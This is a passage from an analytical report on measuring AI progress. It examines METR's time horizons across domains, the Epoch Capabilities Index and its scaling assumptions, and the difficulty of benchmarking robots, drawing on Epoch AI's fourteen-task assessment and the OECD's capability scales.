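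### Clean tasks and messy ones

METR chose tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which are the kind developers can most easily train AI on. The trend may not hold for messier work that these tasks don't cover, even within software.

Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. At any given length, models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. Measuring only clean tasks therefore overstates models' capability and leaves the trend about right. But the test could only compare METR's cleaner tasks with its messier ones, and a computer could score both kinds.

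In one task in the November suite, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to rate, and the researchers found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. These results measure performance at one date, so establishing a trend will require results from several generations of models.

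Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the trend is wrong too, using figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. Naam estimates that on 1 September 2026 the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, 133 times OpenAI's own figure of about 12 minutes for its internal work. The internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

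The gap is probably real, but its size is doubtful. Naam had no METR measurement for these models and inferred the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale that tends to rise with the time horizon. When Naam compares the same models on both sides, the ratio is 33 rather than 133. Some real tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no system could have an 80% horizon.

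Part of any such gap also comes from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. METR tested its agents on repairs to its own code, which took outside contractors 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained that code. The agents' success matched the contractors' times better than the staff's. A two-hour horizon is thus closer to two hours of a newcomer's work than to two hours of an experienced employee's.

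### Nine benchmarks in July 2025

METR tried to look beyond software in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), which reused published scores from nine benchmarks. The best models it covers date from the first half of 2025, so its results describe AI as it was well over a year ago.

Calculating a time horizon requires knowing how long tasks take humans, and most of these benchmarks lacked complete data on this, so METR filled the gaps in several ways. For OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary desktop programs, it used the length of recorded demonstrations. For a set of school mathematics competition problems, Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 of them. For the programming contest problems in LiveCodeBench, Kwa assigned 8, 20 and 40 minutes to easy, medium and hard problems, based on how long similar ones had taken him while preparing for job interviews. *BRIDGE* (2026) argues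 that such rules of thumb become fragile as benchmarks grow more varied and open-ended, and proposes predicting human times from AI performance instead.

Often the only published result was one overall percentage per model, which is not enough to determine both the horizon h and the slope β. In those cases METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and searched for the h at which the formula, averaged over all the tasks, reproduces the score. For example, on an invented benchmark with equal numbers of 5-, 20- and 80-minute tasks, an agent that scores 60% would have a horizon of 36 minutes, because that horizon implies success rates of 85%, 62% and 33%, which average 60%.

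An error in the assumed slope changes the horizon little for agents with scores in the middle of the range, but a lot for those near the top. If the true slope were 1.2, the agent that scores 60% would have a horizon of 31 minutes instead of 36. But for a later agent that scores 90%, a slope of 0.6 gives 6.4 hours and a slope of 1.2 gives 2.4 hours. Growth between the two agents is therefore elevenfold with a slope of 0.6 and less than fivefold with a slope of 1.2. On LiveCodeBench, where METR could also estimate the slope from separate scores for easy, medium and hard problems, it found that the shortcut made growth look too fast. On METR's own software suite, the shortcut usually gave horizons within 25% of the originals.

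On software and reasoning tests, including science questions and mathematics contests, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. METR's software suite was in the middle of this group, so its trend was not an outlier among similar tests.

Horizons for operating a computer by sight, clicking and typing through programs and websites, were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. A fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind. Some of the lag may have come from clumsy tools, since more than 75% of sampled failures on OSWorld involved inaccurate mouse clicks.

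METR concluded that a time horizon made little sense for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos of under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which would mostly reflect how little a video's length affects the difficulty of a question about it. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if the slope relating task length to success was below 0.25 for more than half of the models.

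### The self-driving trend

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, was the only case that involved moving a physical object. Its time horizon doubled about every 20 months, far more slowly than any of the others.

METR could not fit the logistic curve because nobody had tested the driving software on a fixed list of drives. Instead, it used data from a volunteer website on the average distance between disengagements, the moments when a human driver takes over. It converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways, and counted an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. If disengagements occur at a constant rate, on average every k minutes, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/k), which falls to 50% at t = k × ln 2, or about 0.69k.

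Suppose a car goes 100 miles in a city between disengagements. That is 200 minutes of driving, which gives a 50% horizon of 139 minutes. Passengers would care about a reliability closer to 99%, and the car has a 99% chance of needing no help only on drives of up to two minutes. Under this model, changing the percentage changes the horizon's level but not its growth rate, because the horizon at any given percentage is a fixed multiple of k.

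METR notes that drivers may switch on Tesla's software only where they expect it to cope, which would make the estimated horizon too long. If they use it on harder roads as it improves, the data will also understate its progress. METR considered the choice of Tesla a bigger problem. It thought Waymo, which already carries paying passengers without a driver, was probably far ahead, but Waymo did not publish the figures needed. The 20-month figure therefore describes one company's product, and the best self-driving systems may have improved at a different pace.

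The horizon also means something different for driving. METR says elsewhere that 1,000 one-hour maths problems in a row do not make a 1,000-hour task, because later steps in a long task should depend on earlier ones. Much of a long drive repeats the same short task, so Tesla's figure is closer to a measure of reliability than of how complicated a job the system can manage.

### Combining fast and slow trends

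Suppose that a software horizon doubles every 4 months and a driving horizon every 20 months. Over three years, the software horizon doubles nine times and grows by a factor of 512, while the driving horizon doubles 1.8 times and grows by a factor of about 3.5. Any single figure for both depends heavily on how they are averaged.

| Method of combining | Growth over three years |
|---|---|
| Average of the two growth factors | 258-fold |
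| Geometric mean of the two growth factors | 42-fold |
| Growth at the average doubling time, 12 months | 8-fold |

The geometric mean is the natural choice for exponential trends because it averages the number of doublings. Here it is 42, which corresponds to a doubling time of 6.7 months. But it describes neither field, since it is a twelfth of the growth in software and twelve times the growth in driving. The arithmetic mean of the growth factors depends almost entirely on software, and increasingly so the longer the trends run.

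Weights work as they do for success rates, except that they apply to doublings instead of percentage points. If software has 90% of the weight and driving 10%, the weighted geometric mean of growth is 311. With the weights reversed, it is under 6. Each ten points of weight moved from driving to software multiply the measured growth by about 1.6. A summary curve made from whatever tests exist can therefore take almost any value between the two extremes.

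An average across domains is the wrong measure for some questions. For example, METR points out that the date when AI automates a whole field probably depends on the last skills to be automated. A job that requires both writing software and driving would then follow the driving trend, however quickly AI improved at software.

### Where there are no horizons

METR acknowledged that the benchmarks mostly left out the key skills of management and nursing, which it named as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Its comparison included very few fields with short horizons, so METR could not tell whether lagging fields tend to catch up or stagnate. It also thought it plausible that people build benchmarks for fields where progress is likely within months, which would have biased its sample toward fast trends.

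However, METR found that progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any field it examined. A horizon that keeps doubling, even slowly, eventually covers long tasks. METR concluded that in fields where AI could so far replace people only for seconds to minutes, horizons might reach days or weeks within five years. But that depends on the doubling time. Over five years, a one-minute horizon grows to 546 hours if it doubles every 4 months, but only to 8 minutes if it doubles every 20 months.

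Tesla's case doesn't show which pace is typical of physical work, because it differed from the rest of the sample in two ways. It was physical, and it came from everyday use instead of a benchmark. Either difference could explain why it was slow.

METR reached no conclusion about robots that handle objects. It outlined a way to time 18 tasks from RLBench, a robotics benchmark, by the length of the demonstrations supplied with them. It also listed task-by-task RLBench results among the data it most wanted, so that it could check whether longer tasks are harder for robots.

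In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian still described such a measure for robotics as a great opportunity, but doubted that human time would be the best unit for it. Their doubt is reasonable, because a horizon is only meaningful if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the machine. That may not be true of physical work. A person can thread a needle or pick a ripe tomato in seconds, while a security patrol takes hours and consists mostly of steady movement. A robot could therefore have a long horizon on patrols and still fail at nearly every task that takes a person ten seconds.

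## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one scale from 59 benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a broader summary of AI progress by fitting scores on dozens of benchmarks to a single scale of general capability. Models soon saturate any one benchmark, but combining easy benchmarks with hard ones makes it possible to compare models released years apart.

### From scores to a single scale

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). It resembles item response theory but treats a whole benchmark as one question, since many benchmarks publish only an overall score. The formula is

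predicted score = σ(α_b [C_m − D_b])

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ is the same logistic function as in METR's formula. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has a predicted score of 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. As capability rises from 140 to 150, the predicted score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI's puzzles, which have a slope of 0.21.

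A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, by searching for the values that best reproduce the scores. It can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. On the easier one, model X scores 27% and model Y scores 73%, which puts X ten points below the benchmark's difficulty and Y ten points above it. On the harder one, Y scores 27% and model Z scores 73%, so Z is 20 points above Y and 40 above X. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, so their results depended heavily on such links.

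The benchmark scores determine only the relative positions of models and benchmarks. Predictions stay the same if every capability and difficulty rises by ten points, or if they all double and every slope is halved. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit uses no release dates, so the method doesn't assume that newer models are better.

### What the list includes

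Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models, all released in 2023 or later. The benchmarks cover mathematics from school to research level, programming, science, general knowledge, common sense, reading, writing, abstract puzzles, chess and other games, and the use of desktop software. A few come closer to paid work, including GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. The list also includes METR's time horizon.

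None of the 59 benchmarks involves operating a robot. The closest to physical work are PIQA, which consists of written questions about physical common sense, the Visual Physics Comprehension Test, which uses pictures, and CadEval, which tests computer-aided design. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks are far from covering all economically useful tasks and that their own set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

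Some digital work is missing from the index too. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index has almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate index for that field.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* says it looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Scores must also fit on a scale from 0 to 1, which rules out rankings based on head-to-head contests. A robot's success rate would fit that scale, so the scoring requirement doesn't explain the absence of robotics benchmarks.

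The number of benchmarks in a field also affects the result. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and reporting them separately gives it about twice the weight. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, has four entries on the current list, one for each of two difficulty levels in an old and a new version. If a model has scores on both versions, Epoch AI uses only the new one, but the two difficulty levels still count separately. The list also keeps growing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven of the 13 benchmarks Epoch AI had most recently begun tracking also fed into the index. Each addition can shift the scores of old models, because Epoch AI fits the index to all the benchmarks at once.

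### Why a robot test would hardly move the index

Adding robot tests would do little to correct this bias, because the formula gives very little influence to tests whose scores rise slowly. Two invented tests show the difference as capability rises from 130 to 150. On an ordinary benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, the score rises from 27% to 73%. On a robot test, it rises from 10% to 12%. The formula fits those robot scores with a slope of about 0.01 and a difficulty of about 345, almost 200 points above GPT-5's capability score.

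The slow progress therefore makes the test's estimated difficulty very high and its curve very shallow, while the models' estimated capabilities barely change. Adding a slow task family to a weighted average of success rates slows the trend, but in the ECI, GPT-5 stays 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet by definition, however little the two differ at controlling robots.

The robot test would also have little effect on other models' estimated capabilities. Near a capability of 140, one more point raises a model's score by 2.5 percentage points on the ordinary benchmark and 0.1 on the robot test. The information a score carries about capability is proportional to the square of the ratio of this sensitivity to the noise. If both tests have the same noise in percentage points, the robot test carries roughly 600 times less information. Epoch AI now assumes that noise shrinks as scores approach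 0% or 100%, which lowers the ratio to about 240.

According to Epoch AI's page for the index, it gives more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal, which is sensible for telling models apart. But a benchmark carries a lot of signal partly because models are improving on it fast, so a robot test would gain influence if scores on it began to rise quickly. Weight and improvement are therefore correlated by design, and in an ordinary average that correlation biases the trend.

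There are also few models that could link a robot test to the index's 59 benchmarks, since most language models have never controlled a robot. Epoch AI drops any model with fewer than four benchmark scores, which excludes systems built only for robots. If only those systems took a robot test, nothing would connect it to the other benchmarks. A few language models may now be able to provide that link, since language models led Playground's ranking of robot-control systems in November 2026.

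### The case for a general factor

Leaving out robots would matter less if a single underlying ability improved performance at everything, and benchmark scores provide some evidence that one does. Epoch AI compared model rankings on about 15 benchmarks, using pairs of benchmarks with at least five models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a benchmark in another category almost as well as on one in the same category.

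*Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* found a similar general factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. Larger models tended to score higher on it, though the gains shrank as models grew. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one component explains about half the variation in scores, and a higher score on any benchmark raises a model's score on that component.

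The best evidence for the scale is that it predicts results that were not used to build it. Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities from 38 benchmarks that did not include METR's time horizons, yet their estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. If the general factor extends to work that nobody has tested, the index may track progress on that work too, much as IQ scores help predict job performance without testing anyone's job.

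### Shared dates and shared training

However, some of this correlation comes from comparing models of very different ages, as Epoch AI itself warns. METR's results cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one.

The effect can be large. Suppose two skills have nothing in common except that both improve by one unit a year. Each model departs from the trend in each skill by an independent random amount, with a standard deviation of half a unit. If release dates are spread evenly over T years, the correlation between the two skills is

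(T²/12) / (T²/12 + 0.25)

The correlation is 0.92 with six years of releases and 0.25 with one year. Unrelated skills can therefore correlate well above 0.68 when the models span enough years. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would be a better test.

Developers may also be improving many separate abilities at once. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" explanation, in which one ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, from a "contingent" one, in which developers work on each kind of task separately because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation.

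A second, much smaller component slightly supports the contingent explanation. Models that score high on it are good at acting as agents but relatively poor at vision and mathematics. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the gains apparently did not carry over fully to mathematics. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence, and its August 2026 list of open questions still includes why benchmark scores are correlated.

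If the deep explanation is right, better language models should also make better robot controllers, whereas under the contingent explanation, robots will improve mainly when developers pay for robot data and training. Epoch AI suggests testing the two explanations by checking whether scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of some unusual skill follow the general factor. Outsiders would struggle to choose the skill, because they don't know what was in a model's training data and so can't tell what is unusual for it.

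Even a perfect correlation between rankings would not show how fast AI is improving in each domain, as in the earlier example of software, office and physical work. The separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity can't be used to compare rates of progress either, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They can show that a model is unusually good at mathematics for its overall level, but not that AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software.

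### People and models on four scales

A single scale also implies that the more capable of two models has the higher predicted score on every benchmark, because all the slopes are positive. This is roughly true of language models, but not when people take the same tests. Most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI and little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many models do the opposite, so no single ordering of people and models fits both kinds of test.

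In 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI therefore built a version of the index with four scales. They added groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts, and estimated four abilities for each group and model. Each benchmark depends on the four abilities to different degrees, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named the resulting scales after the benchmarks that depended most on each:

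| Scale | Benchmarks that define it | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Science questions, FrontierMath | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as the Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
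| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly saturated tests | Unclear, since nobody has run these tests on recent models |

The four scales predicted left-out scores far better than a single scale did, which is good evidence that one number omits something real. But only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the method has to estimate four abilities per test-taker from an average of about six scores.

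With so little data, repeated runs of the fit produced different sets of scales. The researchers obtained a consistent set only after assuming that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently. The second assumption is awkward for measuring trends because it builds in some of the progress the scales are meant to measure, although strong enough data can override it.

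The contrast between people and models may also be fading. SimpleBench, one of the 59 benchmarks, has over 200 questions about everyday situations, including trick questions. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. The benchmark's page used to say that they outperformed every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but that claim is now crossed out.

More scales don't solve the problem of missing tasks. The method can find an ability only if some benchmarks depend on it, so without robot tests there is no scale for physical skill.

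### Easy questions that models still get wrong

The ECI is designed to show models at their best. If a model has results from several settings, such as different amounts of reasoning, Epoch AI uses the highest score on each benchmark. By contrast, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably models answer questions that most people find easy. For example, one question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

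The exam has 544 questions, arranged in groups of four similar ones. The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated attempts and variants of a question. Chance errors would explain much of that fall, since four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right have only an 89% chance of all being right. Still, 86% is a poor result for anyone who wants a machine to do a simple task unsupervised.

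Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. This is a reason to doubt that strong results on text will carry over to physical work, much of which depends on seeing accurately. But the 73% is a share of errors rather than an error rate, so it partly depends on how many of the questions involve pictures.

Kelly and colleagues also started each group from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, and they wanted failures that would look absurd to a person. Because the exam is built from known weaknesses, a random sample of easy tasks would probably produce fewer errors.

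### A scale without a natural unit

Even for the work the benchmarks cover, it isn't clear what one point on the index represents. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that scores like these can rank models but can't show how far apart they are.

The ECI's zero and the size of its points are arbitrary. GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' original scale and has 150 on the present one, so calling it 15% more capable than a model at 130 is meaningless. Ratios of Celsius temperatures are meaningless too, but differences between those temperatures can be compared. Lewis doubts that differences in ECI can be, because the spacing between models comes from the assumed logistic curve. Going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88% only because of the shape of that curve.

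Suppose we replace every capability C with g(C), where g is any strictly increasing function, and adjust each benchmark's curve to match. Every predicted score stays the same, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether C or g(C) is the better measure.

The choice of scale can decide whether progress looks steady or explosive, even when the models stay in the same order. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, according to its FAQ. If three models released a year apart scored 130, 140 and 150, progress on the ECI would be a steady ten points a year. But if the first model had a time horizon of one hour, the others would have horizons of about four and 16 hours, a gain of about three hours in the first year and 12 in the second.

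Epoch AI is more confident. It says that the scale is linear, that a ten-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it, and that changes in the slope of the trend indicate faster or slower progress. But many people found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, even though Ho and colleagues estimated that capability rose perhaps twice as much in the later step. They suggested that sparse data on older models might partly explain the mismatch.

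Lewis concedes that other reasonable curves would give much the same broad trend. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the scores about as well as the logistic curve. The more serious problem is that the benchmarks change over time, which could make progress appear to accelerate.

Ho and colleagues found that progress sped up around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their original scale, or 1.95 times as fast. METR's time horizons show a similar change at about the same time. The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, is a natural explanation. But when Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The method counted only a doubling of the pace as an acceleration, and the increase in the real data was slightly smaller than that.

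Lewis suggests instead that adding new benchmarks may have made steady progress look faster. Many appeared from 2024 onwards, and most of them tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. The new benchmarks' slopes are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, and including them may have shifted the whole scale towards what the newest models do best. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, shows no acceleration.

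METR's agreement may not be independent evidence either. Its original suite combined very short tasks with much longer ones, and Lewis finds that the trend bends near the point where models move from the short tasks to the long ones. Lewis calls this account far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may be better at separating recent models, in which case the steeper slopes are harmless and the acceleration is real. Fitting the index to a fixed set of benchmarks would help decide between these explanations, but few benchmarks are both hard enough for current models and easy enough for those of 2023.

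One way to avoid the problem of units is to convert an ECI value into predicted benchmark scores, as Epoch AI does in a published chart. A prediction that a model will solve 60% of a known set of problems doesn't depend on what an ECI point means, and anyone can check it. But the chart covers only benchmarks with enough data, so an ECI value can't yet be converted into a prediction about any robot task.

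## What robots can do: Epoch AI's fourteen tasks and the OECD's scales

Robot tests are slow and small compared with language model benchmarks, where a model can answer thousands of questions in an hour. A robot has to attempt each physical task in real time, and someone then has to put everything back before the next attempt. Much of the evidence about robots therefore comes from simulations, company demonstrations and expert judgement.

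### Why robots are hard to test

*ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026) measured how long robot testing takes when people reset the scene and grade the results. One robot station completed 14.8 attempts an hour, and every 100 attempts required about four hours of active human work. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for two-armed robots, requires 2,100 simulated attempts from each system, which would take about 142 hours on one real robot at that rate. Its real-world tests use only 180 attempts per system, ten on each of 18 tasks. Ten attempts give little information about any one task, since a robot that succeeds five times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

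Real conditions also vary in too many ways to test them all. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) lists camera angle, instruction wording, object starting positions and table height among the things that vary. Its researchers ran more than 700 real attempts per task, but could do this for only three tasks.

*X2Real* (2026) points out that results from one laboratory may not hold in another, because laboratories use different robots, rooms and procedures. In RoboDojo's real-world tests, π0.5, a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 21.7% of attempts on one kind of arm and 3.3% on another. Each kind of arm had its own six tasks, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from the hardware.

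Unlike a wrong answer to a benchmark question, a bad movement can break the equipment. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to control real robot arms with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model. They stopped after 33 recorded attempts because Astra's commands kept causing unsafe movements that damaged the hardware.

Simulation avoids most of these problems, since a computer can reset a virtual kitchen instantly and run many copies at once. But simulators still get some of the appearance and physics of the real world wrong, especially where objects touch, bend or slip. They may also miss faults in the robot itself. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) mentions arms that sag and cameras that drift out of calibration, both of which make it harder to position a gripper.

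Automation could make real-world tests take much less human work. In the ScaleEvals method, an AI model looks at the objects left on the table after the last attempt and writes a new task that uses them, so nobody has to reset the scene. Another model grades the video, and it agreed with human graders on 90.7% of its judgements. The method cut human work from four hours to five minutes per 100 attempts.

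ScaleEvals ranked five systems in nearly the same order as a conventional test, but the success rates were very different. The best system succeeded in 31.6% of attempts on the conventional test and 13.1% on ScaleEvals. Because its tasks keep changing, ScaleEvals is better for comparing robots with each other than for tracking their success rate over several years.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent, so people find the older skills effortless and underestimate how complicated they are.

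RoboDojo's results suggest that the paradox still holds for handling objects. In July 2026 the best of ten systems succeeded in 12.8% of real-world attempts at tasks such as hanging up mugs, stacking bowls and capping a pen. Human experts operating the same robot arms by remote control succeeded every time, so the arms were capable of every task. However, the experts each had more than 1,500 hours of practice at remote control. In simulation, a similar group succeeded in only 76% of attempts, against 8.8% for the best system.

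The paradox also shows up within a single system. In a simulated test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra did well when the task was hard to understand and badly when the movement was hard to perform. Astra succeeded in 60% of attempts at arranging objects to make the largest number, compared with 4.7% for the best specialised robot system. But it never succeeded at inserting tubes into a rack, which the best specialised system did in 59.3% of attempts.

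Mobility, one of Moravec's examples, is now a partial exception, since robots that move around without handling much are already in commercial use. Epoch AI's robot report, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), attributes this mainly to tolerance for error. A robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course, but it can't pick up a glass with that much error. Navigation also involves no contact forces, and navigation skills learned in simulation transfer to the real world more reliably than manipulation skills do.

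The paradox is about which abilities are hard for machines, and it gives no reason to expect slow progress once machines begin to acquire those abilities.

### Epoch AI's fourteen tasks

Rivière and Denain assessed autonomous robots on 14 tasks in February 2026. They excluded robots that follow a script or have a remote human operator, which rules out most industrial robots. For each task they looked at whichever robot did best, whatever its shape, and considered four things:

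- reliability, meaning how often the robot succeeds and how it fails
- speed compared with a person
- cost and operating constraints
- transfer, a robot's ability to do a learned task with new objects or in new places without retraining

They then placed each task at one of five stages.

| Stage | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking and placing varied items; navigating underwater |
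| Pilot deployment | Real use, limited in area or scope | Transporting a person inside a building; delivering food |
| Validated in lab | Most of the required abilities, with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
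| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

All three navigation tasks had reached at least pilot use, compared with one of the 11 tasks in industry and the home.

That task was warehouse picking. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, stores and retrieves items, adjusting its grip for a book or a bag of sweets. It works at close to human speed and calls a person when it can't handle something. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people, although an employee has to bring it to the right place. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such robots succeed more than 99% of the time.

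Warehouse robots achieve this partly because companies can design the work around them. Vulcan operates in an area without people and can barely move from its spot. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Nomagic, which makes picking robots, surrounds its AI with an engineered "harness" that the company expects better models to make partly unnecessary. Such robots also still can't handle every item. Amazon's newer Blue Jay robot handles 75% of the items in a warehouse, according to The Robot Report (2026).

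How hard laundry is for a robot depends heavily on how varied the items are. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help, and DYNA's robots folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months. Clothes are harder. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on more difficult items such as jeans, which took its robot at least ten times as long as a person. Rivière and Denain therefore rated household laundry as validated in the lab, even though robots were already folding towels commercially.

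Whether robots can insert cables also depends on how one defines the task. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoid robots insert connectors on flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability and at human speed. But Rivière and Denain defined their task as connecting three kinds of cable inside a PC case, where space is tight and visibility is poor, and no robot had attempted it. RoboDojo's July results also suggest that plugging things in remains difficult for general-purpose systems. Ten systems each tried ten times to plug in a charger with real robot arms, and all 100 attempts failed.

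Robots had made little progress on furniture assembly. In the best demonstration, a robot at Berkeley held planks in place while a person put in all the screws. The robot could work with only one kind of plank, and the last plank had special handles attached. The task as defined also requires the robot to build a model it has never seen, using tools and parts of many shapes.

Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but didn't consider speed the main obstacle, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. This argument is only partly convincing for industry, because the humanoid that sorted packages was about four times slower than an average worker. In 20 hours it would do five hours' worth of human work, less than one shift. Speed matters less in a home, where the owner can go out and leave the robot working.

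They considered transfer to new objects and settings the main bottleneck. In one demonstration, a robot unlocked a door with a key, but it oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably learned that particular lock. A factory can use a robot that works with only one lock, but a household robot has to cope with new pans, different bedding and rearranged furniture. The best evidence of transfer came from laundry and tidying. Physical Intelligence's robots folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home and tidied homes that were not in their training data, though they often failed at first.

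Rivière and Denain chose the 14 tasks partly for their economic importance, but also required that each have enough demonstrations or deployments to assess. The tasks are therefore not a random sample of physical work. They exclude work that no robot company has tried, so the typical stage across all physical work is probably lower than in the table.

### Why the assessment gives no trend line

A trend requires comparable results from at least two dates, and these results come from one. Repeating the assessment would help, but the evidence would still be difficult to compare, because companies choose what to demonstrate and when. Most robot videos are short, heavily edited and often sped up. If a robot succeeds at a task one time in five, developers who film ten attempts have an 89% chance of recording at least one success. Viewers can't tell that recording from one of a robot that always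 succeeds.

Companies also don't repeat the same demonstration every year. A new video usually features a different robot, different objects and a different room, so a better performance might come from an easier set-up. If nobody has tested a laundry-folding robot on unfamiliar clothes, it's also unclear whether it can fold more than the few shirts it was trained on.

Company claims can't fill this gap. In May 2026 Genesis AI said its new model gave robots "human-level physical manipulation capabilities", according to The Robot Report's *Genesis AI introduces GENE-26.5 model for more dexterous robot manipulation* (2026), which illustrated the claim with two-handed cooking. Rivière and Denain place cooking at the earliest stage in their assessment. To get past that stage under their definition, a robot would need to prepare whole meals and learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations.

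The stages are also too coarse to plot as a capability curve. A robot whose success rate rises from 60% to 90% may stay "validated in lab", then reach pilot use because its price fell or a city gave permission. The gaps between stages have no fixed size, so averaging the stages would mean little.

### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, takes a broader approach. Its AI Capability Indicators rate AI separately in nine domains, on scales from 1 to 5, where level 5 means full human equivalence. Two of the scales concern robots. Manipulation covers handling objects, while robotic intelligence covers combining perception, movement and decisions to act independently. The OECD gives typical tasks for each level, including these:

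| Level | Manipulation | Robotic intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Helping a person get dressed | Assisting people with disabilities at home |
| 4 | Unloading a dishwasher | Cooking with whatever ingredients are available |
| 3 | Setting a table for a meal | Both transporting things and cleaning in a hospital |
| 2 | Putting toy blocks from a table into a container | Moving materials around a factory |
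| 1 | Moving cereal boxes from fixed locations | Vacuuming a floor |

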